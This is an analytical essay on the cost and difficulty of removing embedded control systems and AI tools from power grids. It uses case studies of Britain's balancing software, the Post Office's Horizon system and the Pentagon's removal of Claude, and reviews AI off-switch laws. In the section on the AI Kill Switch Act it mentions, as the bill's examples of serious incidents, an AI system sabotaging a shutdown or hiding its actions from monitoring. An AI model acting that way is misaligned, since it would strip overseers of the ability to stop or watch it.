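Several steps in restarting a grid after a blackout depend less on the control room's software than one might expect. Some power stations can start without supply from the grid, and their staff don't need SCADA to do it. These stations first supply small separate areas, called islands. Staff keep each island's frequency steady with the stations' own equipment, and trained technicians at the substations connect the islands.

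Most of the extra work comes from replacing the readings and remote commands that SCADA normally carries. To open a breaker, a control-room operator has to call someone at the substation, who opens it and reports the result. Other staff stay at substations to read out voltages. Companies would take some of these substation staff from line maintenance or construction teams, and one company learned from an exercise that such people need regular refresher training.

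The control room needs more people too. Some companies appoint "pinners", who mark on a paper map which lines are live. One has a "communicator" to sort the reports from the field. Others bring in staff to write the log, keep the regional coordinator informed or use a spreadsheet to add up the spare generating capacity on each island.

All of this depends on people being able to talk to each other. The companies expected a large blackout to overload mobile networks. They all had satellite or other wireless systems as backup, but satellite links may run short of capacity, and their delay makes conversation harder. Most companies wanted to own their communications equipment so that they would not depend on an outside supplier in an emergency. FERC recommended that companies practise restoration using only the backup systems.

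Power at the substations is another limit. Their batteries typically last at least eight hours, but the companies expected full restoration after a widespread blackout to take more than a day, even with SCADA. Some companies have installed generators at their most important substations. One company pointed out that a fuel delivery could fail if the truck was behind a garage door that needed electricity to open.

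The answers are probably optimistic, because FERC and NERC chose companies they considered competent, and the companies mostly described what they would do rather than demonstrating it. But the basic conclusion is credible because the companies had planned in detail who would be stationed where, what they would write down and how they would get there.

Their plans also use a lot of software. Engineers would use separate power-flow programs to test the next steps, particularly in the later stages, when the restored grid is larger. Some companies that balance generation and consumption keep a simple backup program that calculates the area control error from a separate data source. Grid operators can therefore prepare both people and a simpler system in advance as the fallback for a complex one.

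Even then, staff would run the grid differently. They might keep several islands separate for longer, so that a new failure could not bring down everything the company had restored. This is a sensible precaution after a blackout, but in normal operation it would be a serious loss, because separate islands cannot share spare generation or trade with one another.

### From an hour to a year

In one respect, removing an AI tool should be easier than coping with the failures described so far. The companies in NERC's figures lost parts of the EMS itself, whereas a grid operator that disabled an AI adviser would normally keep SCADA, the state estimator and the N-1 check, and could choose a quiet day to do it. A control room that can manage for an hour without its EMS can almost certainly do the same without GridOptions.

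During a short failure, control-room operators can rely on work the software did before it stopped. They have the day's plan and the latest N-1 results, and the grid may not have changed much since. Removing the software is harder because operators need a new plan the next day. If the software used to make that plan, someone now has to make it every day, in all kinds of weather.

Staffing changes as well. FERC's companies generally planned 12-hour shifts for field staff in an emergency. Suppose a grid operator has to keep one person at each of 60 substations around the clock. With two people taking turns at each, it needs 120, and each of them works 84 hours a week. People can do that for a few days after a blackout. On a 40-hour week, each post needs

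168 / 40 = 4.2 people

so the operator needs 252 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. It can borrow the first 120 from other departments for a few days, but it has to hire most of the 252, or give up the work they used to do.

Those figures are for substations, where Ukraine's crews showed that manual work can continue for months. An AI tool would take over decisions about planning or balancing the grid. If it failed, the shortage would be of people who can make those decisions, and they take longer to train than people who read meters. Retired staff or experts from a neighbouring company might cover the first weeks.

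During a short failure, staff also have the clear goal of getting the software running again. Companies keep specialists on site to repair it, and NERC measures the specialists' success by how quickly it comes back. A grid operator that permanently removes a faulty AI system needs people who can do the system's work, and it could have an excellent repair team but no one who can do that work.

A grid operator could test how well it works without a tool before it has to, by switching the tool off for a month, including days with difficult weather, while keeping it ready to return. Control-room operators would have to make new plans long after the tool's last results had gone out of date, and managers could see whether decisions got worse or overtime rose. A month-long test would reveal far more about working without the tool than another year of hour-long failures, though it would not show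 what happens after experienced operators retire.

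## What has it taken to remove an embedded system?

A grid operator that switches off a tool for a month can switch it back on if the trial goes badly. Removing it permanently involves many more people. Managers have to admit that something is wrong, a regulator may have to approve the spending, and suppliers have to deliver a replacement. Someone may also have to answer for the years the faulty system was in use.

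Three organisations have tried to remove systems that were deeply embedded in their work. Britain's electricity system operator has spent more than a decade replacing its balancing software, the only one of the three systems that runs a grid. The UK Post Office kept using an accounting system called Horizon for years after a court confirmed its faults. The US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's Claude, the only AI system of the three, in just over seven months in 2026.

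### Britain's balancing software

To keep the grid in balance, Britain's control room pays power stations, wind farms and batteries to raise or lower their output at short notice, through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. National Grid ran the control room before NESO became a separate organisation. Johnson, who managed National Grid's change to a new balancing system, describes the old one in *Electricity Balancing System* as essentially manual. It was designed in the 1980s for a handful of coal units and now had to handle hundreds of units of all kinds. National Grid wanted to replace it because it had reached the end of its life, not because it made mistakes.

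The replacement, the Electricity Balancing System (EBS), would work out and send many of the instructions automatically. It fell behind schedule before the control room could use it. In its *EBS update* (2014), National Grid moved the start date to July 2016 and gave two main reasons. EBS had to combine energy balancing, spare capacity and network limits, which was harder to program than the supplier had assumed. The operating rules for pumped storage and for interconnectors, the cables to neighbouring countries, were also difficult to test. The outsourcing company Capita reviewed the test methods, and National Grid then replanned all the remaining tests, allowing two spare months for further problems.

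Johnson, in *Replacement of the Balancing Mechanism system*, sets out how National Grid meant to switch over:

1. Staff run both systems side by side, first for day-ahead planning and then for scheduling within the day. EBS takes over each task once it has proved itself.
2. Staff use EBS for short trials of real-time instructions and then return to the old system.
3. EBS takes over real-time instructions as well. Both systems still receive the full data, so staff can go back at any time.
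4. Staff switch the old system off, which the plan labels the "point of no return".

Every step before the last is reversible, which makes this a good model for removing any control-room system. Before going ahead, National Grid also required that control-room operators and IT staff be trained and authorised, that EBS keep working through a switch to its backup site, and that analysts compare its decisions with the old system's and check its effect on market prices.

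The side-by-side run of the scheduling tools began on 15 August, apparently in 2016. Johnson reported that the company had underestimated how long the transition would take. Control-room operators were learning to schedule on EBS while training to send real-time instructions with it, which caused what Johnson called "learning overload". Some functions still needed workarounds, which made each task more complicated. National Grid postponed the training on real-time instructions to the new year and the full trials to the spring.

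In any control room, the people who have to learn the new system are also needed to test it and to keep the grid running. Suppose, as an invented example, that a control room has 50 operators who each need ten days of training, and the roster can spare two people a day. The training takes 250 working days, or about a year. If running both systems side by side occupies one of those two people, the training takes two years.

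EBS never fully replaced the old software, which the control room was still using in December 2023 to plan and send instructions. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Mechanism System Updates* describes changes that would make the old software less reliant on EBS, so that the operator could retire EBS in 2024. EBS had become embedded enough that removing it needed its own project, and the old software would stay in use after EBS was gone. The operator expected the retirement to save about £30.2 million in the first year and a further £5.2 million for the following three years.

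The old software had meanwhile become more useful. The same set of upgrades cut the time needed to send an instruction to a battery or small generator from 30 seconds to 10, which could raise the number of instructions from 100 to 300 a day. Customers benefit from improvements like this straight away, but the eventual replacement will have to match each of them.

### The second attempt

The next replacement is the Open Balancing Platform (OBP). When the operator consulted the industry about it in 2022, one participant asked how confident anyone could be after EBS. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Capability Strategic Review 2022*, which collects the industry's questions and the operator's answers, lists several lessons: delivering small pieces often, keeping people with the relevant expertise, and avoiding a "big bang" in which everything changes at once.

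Some participants wanted the operator to solve the problem by hiring more staff. One asked whether doubling the control-room team would save money until the new software arrived. The operator replied that it already added staff at busy times, but that extra people don't help where all the data has to pass through a single interface. A grid operator that removes an AI tool may likewise find that the limits of its remaining software prevent extra staff from helping. Another participant asked whether more staff could speed up the development work. The operator said this would be difficult because few people had the skills to work on the old systems, and the control room could not easily release its experts.

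National Grid ESO's *Balancing Capability Strategic Review Report* (2022) divides the work on the Open Balancing Platform (OBP) into a core and eight further releases. OBP takes full control only in the seventh. Until then, the operator has to keep the old systems fit for use and build several functions twice. For example, the market soon needed a scheme for managing wind power in the south of Scotland, so the operator planned to add it to the old systems and then build it again in OBP. The operator accepted this duplication only for a limited time, because it could not extend support for the old systems beyond 2030.

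OBP has got further than EBS did. Its first phase went live with the aim of replacing both the Balancing Mechanism software and a smaller dispatch platform by 2027, according to Energy Live News' *ESO replaces Balancing Mechanism with new platform*. The smaller platform handles services outside the Balancing Mechanism. NESO revised the date for moving one group of these services to OBP to 31 March 2026, and apologised for the delay in confirming it. The smaller platform kept running until then so that the units providing them could still take part in the market. By May 2026, NESO had moved two services to OBP and replaced two others with new ones.

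Outside companies have to change too, because generators and traders exchange data and instructions with the control room over dedicated links. NESO is moving these links from the old software to OBP in stages and will change the network routes behind them afterwards. For EBS, National Grid had required companies to test their links, change their firewalls and have their own systems certified. Many therefore prepared for EBS, which never fully replaced the old system.

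The programme also brings AI into British balancing. The control room has to hold some generating capacity in reserve, and with fixed settings it tends to hold more than it needs. NESO describes a tool that uses machine-learning models to set the amount based on demand, wind and the state of the system. If these models prove faulty, the old fixed settings would be a good fallback because staff could use them without relearning anything, though they would waste some money.

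If OBP meets its 2027 target, replacing the old software will have taken at least 13 years, counting from the 2014 delay. The slow replacement was tolerable because the old software still worked, but a grid operator with a faulty AI tool would have to work around the fault while it waited. However, the Balancing Mechanism software is connected to hundreds of outside units, whereas an advisory tool like GridOptions could be removed without anyone outside the control room having to change anything.

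### Horizon: the cost of admitting a fault

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches across the UK from 1999. It sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office made subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, repay these false shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from its early years, but the Post Office insisted it was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Courts, and later Parliament, overturned hundreds of convictions.

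The Post Office's position had become harder to abandon with every year that it used Horizon, quite apart from the cost of new software or training. Its prosecutions relied on Horizon's figures, so each conviction added another case that would be in doubt if it admitted a serious fault. After several hundred convictions, such an admission exposed the Post Office to far larger claims for compensation than it would have after one.

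Branches kept using Horizon even after the judgment. They needed it to take payments, provide banking services and keep their accounts, and the Post Office could hardly have returned thousands of branches to paper. The judge had also found the version then in use much more robust than the earlier ones, which made keeping it less reckless.

The Post Office set out to replace Horizon with its own system by 2025. The expected cost rose from about £180 million to about £1.1 billion, and the Post Office gave up the in-house project and turned to commercial software. In mid-2025, more than five years after the judgment, branches were still using Horizon.

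Denial of its faults explains much of why Horizon stayed in use before 2019. After that, the faults were public and the Post Office wanted to leave, but replacing the system was the main obstacle. A grid operator could get stuck in the same way even if it is honest about a tool's faults.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude had quickly become part of military work. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. Claude's most important use was in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that organises intelligence, such as satellite images and drone footage. Officials used Claude with this data to identify possible targets and write short briefs for their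 superiors.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and had no connection to weapons. In grid automation terms, it was an advisory system, so unlike disabling a load-frequency controller, removing it did not leave a machine without a controller.

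The removal began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another provider, as Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*.

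The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their military work. A source told Reuters that the Pentagon was then relying on Claude to support its operations in Iran (*Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, The Straits Times).

### Why seven months and not seven minutes

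A source close to Palantir, quoted in Scientific American, said that installing a different model is simple and takes only minutes. The hard part was everything that staff and contractors had built around Claude. The best account is a Reuters report in Air Force Times, based on interviews in March with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous.

Maven contained many prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In some cases staff went back to doing this by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. This return to manual work was possible partly because Claude had been in use for less than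 two years and people still knew how to do the work.

New software also needs security approval before it can run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Many staff didn't want to stop using Claude. One contractor said that career IT people hated the order to remove it because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Some staff delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle.

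Such delay can be rational. Suppose rebuilding a workflow takes 100 hours and there is a 40% chance that the government will withdraw the order before the deadline. A team that leaves the work as late as possible saves 40 hours on average. But if every team reasons this way, they all start late and compete for the same specialists, and the organisation misses its deadline. Control-room staff would have a similar reason to wait if the supplier of a faulty tool promised to fix it in the next update.

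The six months ended in late August with Claude still in use. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised doubts about it (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

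Anthropic was meanwhile fighting the order in court. On 27 August a judge in California sided with the company over wider federal restrictions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). Staff who hoped for a reversal therefore had some reason to until shortly before the end.

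On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The removal took 220 days and missed its deadline by more than five weeks. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, says the reason for the delay is unclear. Kahn told the BBC that the time it took shows that such tools "are not just plug and play".

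### How much did the Pentagon lose?

Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about Maven. Michael said in September that all the work on it had moved to other models "months ago". But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven, and that the Pentagon was still using it for intelligence work and operations against Iran in the week before the October statement. Some of these people may have had out-of-date information, or Maven may have moved in parts. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in a smooth exit. By both accounts, the Pentagon missed the August deadline.

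They also disagree about the quality of the replacements. In March a contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael told reporters that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Neither statement is a measurement, and the models may well have improved in those six months.

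An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, rather than on the platform's models.

Users learn through trial and error where a model tends to go wrong. Kahn warned that after a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Control-room operators who replaced one AI adviser with another would face the same problem, and the new tool could be more dangerous in its first weeks than the old one was just before the switch.

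### What the Pentagon case can't tell a grid operator

Claude had not failed, and nobody had to prove that it was faulty, which could take months for a grid tool. But its users also had no reason of their own to want it gone. Staff who had seen a tool make dangerous mistakes would probably resist its removal less.

Other models could also take over. xAI won approval for classified work in the same week as the order, according to NPR's report on Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks soon afterwards. So most of the removal involved switching to another model rather than going back to working without one. These companies sell general-purpose models that can summarise documents for any customer, whereas a tool trained to run one country's grid has few rivals, and none of them could start work within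 weeks.

The Pentagon removed Claude in much less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certification. The case is evidence that embedding slows removal and that a determined organisation can still overcome this. The Pentagon had unusual advantages, including a president and a defense secretary who had publicly staked their authority on the outcome. One official said that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this", but a grid operator's managers could hardly count on the same compliance.

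The three cases differ so much that their times and costs are not directly comparable, but the differences are informative.

| | British balancing software | Horizon | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to leave | Age | Proven faults | Dispute over terms of use |
| Time | At least 13 years if OBP is complete in 2027 | More than five years after the judgment, and unfinished in mid-2025 | Just over seven months |
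| Money | About £30 million expected first-year saving from retiring the failed replacement | In-house replacement estimate rose from about £180 million to £1.1 billion | Officials gave no figure for the cost of removal |
| Main obstacles | Testing, and the time of control-room operators | Denial, then trouble with the replacement | Rebuilding and approving the software around the model |
| Outcome | First replacement failed, second in progress | In-house replacement abandoned | Complete, after a missed deadline |

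The speed of removal seems to have depended more on whether a substitute was ready and how long the system had been in place than on how severe its faults were. Horizon had done the most harm, yet the Post Office was still using it years after the judgment. Claude, which worked well, was removed within the year. Three cases can't establish this pattern, but it fits the economic theory of switching costs.

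### The costs of deciding to leave

Before engineers start removing a system, managers have to accept that they made a mistake or that circumstances have changed. People find this easier when they can share the blame. Michael said openly that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic. When a participant asked Britain's operator in 2022 what had gone wrong with its plans for a more volatile grid, it answered, "Nothing has gone wrong", but elsewhere in the same document it listed the lessons it had learned from EBS.

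Liability makes it more expensive to admit that a grid tool is faulty, because many of these tools decide who gets paid. Owners of batteries and other small units in Britain have complained that the control room passes them over for units that cost more. National Grid ESO acknowledged these "skips" and said that it can sometimes recognise them only with hindsight. If an AI tool with a hidden bias were choosing the units, the operator would have to consider every payment since the tool went live. An admission in year seven could invite claims for seven years of lost income, so the operator's lawyers might prefer a quiet correction to a public removal. However, the British operator publishes data on its dispatch decisions, which makes long concealment less likely.

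The operator also needs someone to pay for the work. Most grid operators are regulated monopolies that recover their costs from customers, and the regulator decides which costs are reasonable. In Britain the regulator is Ofgem, and its *Business Plan 2 Final Determinations* (2023) covers an assessment of the system operator's total spending, value-for-money scores and a framework for monitoring costs. The operator had listed as one of the risks to OBP that Ofgem might not approve its costs.

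An operator can justify the cost of new software by its benefits. The operator estimated that its new balancing tools would save consumers up to £191 million over the regulatory period. Removing a faulty tool is harder to justify, because customers only get back something they thought they had already paid for, and a regulator may well ask why they should pay twice. The operator can point to the harm avoided, as National Grid ESO did when it valued the upkeep of its existing systems at £21 million or more for preventing a serious outage. But it would then have to say publicly how much damage its own tool could do, which brings back the problem of liability.

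### The costs of carrying it out

Procurement starts with finding out where the old system is. The Pentagon had to order its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, because Claude was also inside products that it bought from other companies. A grid operator could have the same trouble if several of its suppliers built on the same AI model. The operator then has to choose a new supplier, who may misjudge the work, as the supplier of EBS did. The Pentagon's contractors also had to choose between moving to a rival model quickly and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it if the politics changed. The reversible route leaves more of the old system in place.

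Recertification favours the system already in use. The faulty tool passed its tests years ago and stays approved until someone withdraws the approval, while its replacement has to be certified from the beginning. The conditions National Grid set for EBS were sensible, but they also kept the old system in use. Where the fallback is people, the operator may have to train and authorise them again, which causes similar delays.

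Running two systems in parallel makes a switch less risky but takes extra money and staff for as long as it lasts. The same applies when control-room operators take a task back from an AI tool. They should first spend some time making the same decisions alongside it, so that managers can compare the results. During that period, the grid operator pays for both the tool and the staff.

These costs can reverse the result of the earlier numerical example, in which an operator that finds the fault in year three gains 60 by leaving at once. Suppose that approvals and parallel running take 18 months and that running both costs an extra 20 a year. Only three and a half years of savings remain, worth 105. The one-off cost of reversion is 90, as before, and the parallel running costs 30. The result is

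105 − 90 − 30 = −15

so the operator is better off keeping the faulty tool. Without the delay, removal stops paying for itself after year five. With it, the limit comes after two and a half years, even if the staff have forgotten nothing and the grid has not changed.

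## What do laws and regulators require about switching AI off?

A regulator or government could order a grid operator to remove an AI system even if keeping it were cheaper, but there is no known case of this. The evidence on legal duties therefore comes from laws, bills and regulators' orders, and most of those that deal with AI are too new to have a track record.

Some rules require a switch that stops the AI system, some require a fallback that keeps the grid running afterwards, and some require only a document, such as a policy or a report.

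| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | A switch, with a fallback optional | In force, but these duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of AI that controls critical infrastructure | A document | In force since April 2025 |
| New York's order on AI at utilities | The state's utilities | A document, twice a year | In force |
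| Connecticut's petition | Nobody yet | A review of utilities' AI use | Filed in October 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI developers | A switch, and possibly a fallback for customers | A bill in a House committee |
| NERC reliability standards | North American grid operators | A backup for the control centre, and trained staff | In force |

Government agencies in several countries have also issued joint guidance on AI in industrial control, but it is voluntary.

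### The EU AI Act: a stop button from December 2027

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk.

It is hard to tell which grid tools are safety components. Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that monitors transformers for dangerous overheating would fit this description, but a tool that the control room needs to balance the grid might not. On a literal reading, a tool could therefore drop out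 of the high-risk category because the grid had come to depend on it. However, recitals aren't binding, and courts may read the category more broadly.

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its developer to design it so that people can oversee it. They must be able to ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

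A robot arm can reach a safe state by stopping where it is, but a grid keeps changing after its software stops. Suppose an AI system sets the output of several batteries, and pressing the stop button freezes each battery at its last setting. Ten minutes later those settings may be wrong, and a person or another system has to choose new ones. The grid operator has to provide that replacement, even if the developer provides the stop button.

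Article 15 of the act allows developers to use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust, but does not require them to. The requirement for competent overseers comes closer to protecting manual skill, but someone can be competent to supervise a tool without being able to do its work.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable applies to sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. Those sections contain the rules on oversight and robustness as well as the duties of companies that use AI.

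The act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in service when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A grid operator could therefore install a tool in autumn 2027 and keep it for years without meeting Article 14, while any AI system that replaced it would have to comply. If the old tool proved faulty, compliance would add to the cost of replacing it. Even a thorough repair might count as a significant change and bring the tool under the act, which gives the operator a reason to prefer small fixes.

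Swissgrid's Optimizer normally falls outside the act because Switzerland is not in the EU.

### Montana: how a tested fallback became a policy document

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), introduced by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, but it also covers AI in critical infrastructure such as power plants. The first version required both a switch to turn the AI off and a fallback, but legislators removed both requirements before passing it.

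| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls critical infrastructure, wholly or partly | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, with exceptions |
| Disabling | The user must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No requirement |
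| Working without the AI | The user needs a fallback and a plan to continue operating | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | The user must put it into practice, review it every year and test it | The user must develop one after deploying the system |

The introduced bill also directed users to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. But it did not define a reasonable amount of time, and it required a return to human control even for tasks that people cannot do, such as load-frequency control. A company that used AI for load-frequency control would have needed a simpler automatic controller to fall back on. The bill's section on fallback would have allowed this, but its section on disabling did not mention it.

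The version that the Montana Legislature enacted requires much less. The policy must be reasonable and take into account a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law sets no deadline for writing it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts, so a company that already has one may not need to write anything new. Neither version names an agency to check compliance or sets a penalty for ignoring the duty.

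MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) calls the remaining safety requirement "pretty narrow" and notes that the act doesn't define a consequential decision. The act's exceptions, which closely resemble a list in the EU AI Act, narrow the requirement further. They include AI that performs a preparatory task or improves the result of something a person has already done. An advisory tool like GridOptions might be exempt because it helps prepare for a decision that operators make themselves. The Optimizer makes its own choices, so it would be harder to exempt.

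The legislators also changed one of the act's examples of a compelling government interest, which any state restriction on the private use of computers must serve. In the introduced bill, the example was ensuring that people could shut down an AI system controlling critical infrastructure and take over. In the enacted version, it is ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by an AI system develops a risk management policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that an off switch serves a compelling interest, but an agency that wanted to require one would not have the act's explicit support.

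MultiState doesn't give the legislators' reasons. It reports that fear of foreign competition and a change in federal policy had slowed AI regulation in many states that year, and Zolnikov blamed other states' rules on fear-mongering. Cost may also have mattered, since writing a policy might take a few weeks, whereas keeping a tested fallback costs money every year.

### New York and Connecticut: finding out what utilities use

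On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. Utilities had 60 days to file the first reports, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. If that period ran from the day of the vote, it ended on 16 November. National Grid, one of the utilities, promised to provide the inventory the commission had asked for. There is no known public analysis of the first filings.

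Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities use more AI. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in such infrastructure "a new risk category". The state's commission wants to know how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI, and will use the answers to decide what further rules it needs. Its chairman, Rory Christian, said some uses may benefit customers.

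Dependency on an AI tool is a different risk from the tool's failure, and a regulator would need different information to track it. Incident reports could be used to track failures, but to track dependency the regulator would have to know who could do the tool's work if it stopped, and when they last did it. A utility could file accurate inventories of its AI tools for ten years while the last people who knew how to do that work retired.

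An inventory is still a useful start. If it includes AI inside the products that New York's utilities buy, it should spare them the search that the Pentagon's contractors had to make for Claude. Twice-yearly reports could also show when a utility lets a tool act without approval, if the commission asks about that.

The order applies to utilities such as National Grid. The control room that balances New York's high-voltage grid belongs to a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, which answers mainly to federal regulators.

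Connecticut is at an earlier stage. On 13 October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) to review how utilities use AI. They cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). PURA is not known to have responded publicly.

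Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports that the petitioners want utilities to disclose every AI system in use, its purpose, the level of human oversight and the procedures that govern it. The request covers grid operations, forecasting, storm response and outside suppliers. The petitioners also argue that reliance on AI weather models has already harmed utilities' storm response in other states, and that recent wildfires in California grew ten times bigger than an AI forecast used by a utility there had predicted.

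Those examples concern bad forecasts. They don't show that the utilities couldn't stop using the models, and a utility could presumably go back to a conventional forecast within days. The question about human oversight is closer to the problem of lock-in, but the answer may be falsely reassuring, because a utility could truthfully report that a person supervises every decision even if that person couldn't make the decision alone.

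### The AI Kill Switch Act: a switch in the developer's hands

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would instead place duties on the companies that develop AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. If the department found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a developer to take any of these steps.

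Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it to pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the developer offers it to outside customers, and the developer and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Few tools made for control rooms would qualify. The bill matters for grids mainly because utilities and their suppliers are starting to build on general-purpose models.

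Suppose a utility relies on software that runs on such a model, and Homeland Security orders the developer to shut it down. The developer has to comply as soon as practicable and, where it can, notify users and tell them how the order may affect them. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to decide, but the model stays off while it waits. The bill gives only the developer a right to appeal, so the utility might have no say in when the model returns. It might also get little or no warning of the shutdown.

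When the Department of Homeland Security writes rules under the bill, it must consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring developers to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. The department could reject that requirement, so Anadolu is accurate in saying that developers "could" have to provide a backup.

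An earlier version of the model is a good fallback if an update caused the fault, but a poor one if both versions have the same flaw. The developer can restore only the model, so a utility that has to work without any AI needs its own staff or simpler software.

Most ordinary faults would not trigger an order. The bill's examples of a serious incident include an AI system that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A tool that bought 5% too much control energy would probably have to cause very large losses before the department could act, and by then the utility might have used it for years.

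Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the main case against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. Thierer doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion and thinks they are more likely to misuse it. A mandatory standard could also create "a false baseline of safety" if companies met the minimum and went no further. Foreign developers would escape the law, which could put American ones at a disadvantage.

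Supporters of the bill reply that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. On this view, customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it.

For a grid operator, Beall's argument and Thierer's warning about a false baseline can both be right. If a kill switch makes managers more comfortable with AI, they may give it more of the control room's work and assume that the supplier's ability to stop the model has dealt with the risk. The control room would then depend more on a system that the government could switch off. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about continuity for businesses. The risk of a shutdown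 makes a fallback on the customer's side more valuable, but it does not justify leaving dangerous models running.

### What grid reliability standards already require

NERC's reliability standards come closest to requiring a fallback in the control room, though they weren't written to regulate AI. They are mandatory in the United States, where FERC approves them, and in much of Canada. The relevant standards apply to the organisations that balance and operate the high-voltage grid.

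Standard EOP-008 requires each organisation to have a plan for continuing its work elsewhere if it loses its control centre, with a transition of no more than two hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. Every year, staff must test the plan and run the grid from the backup for at least two continuous hours.

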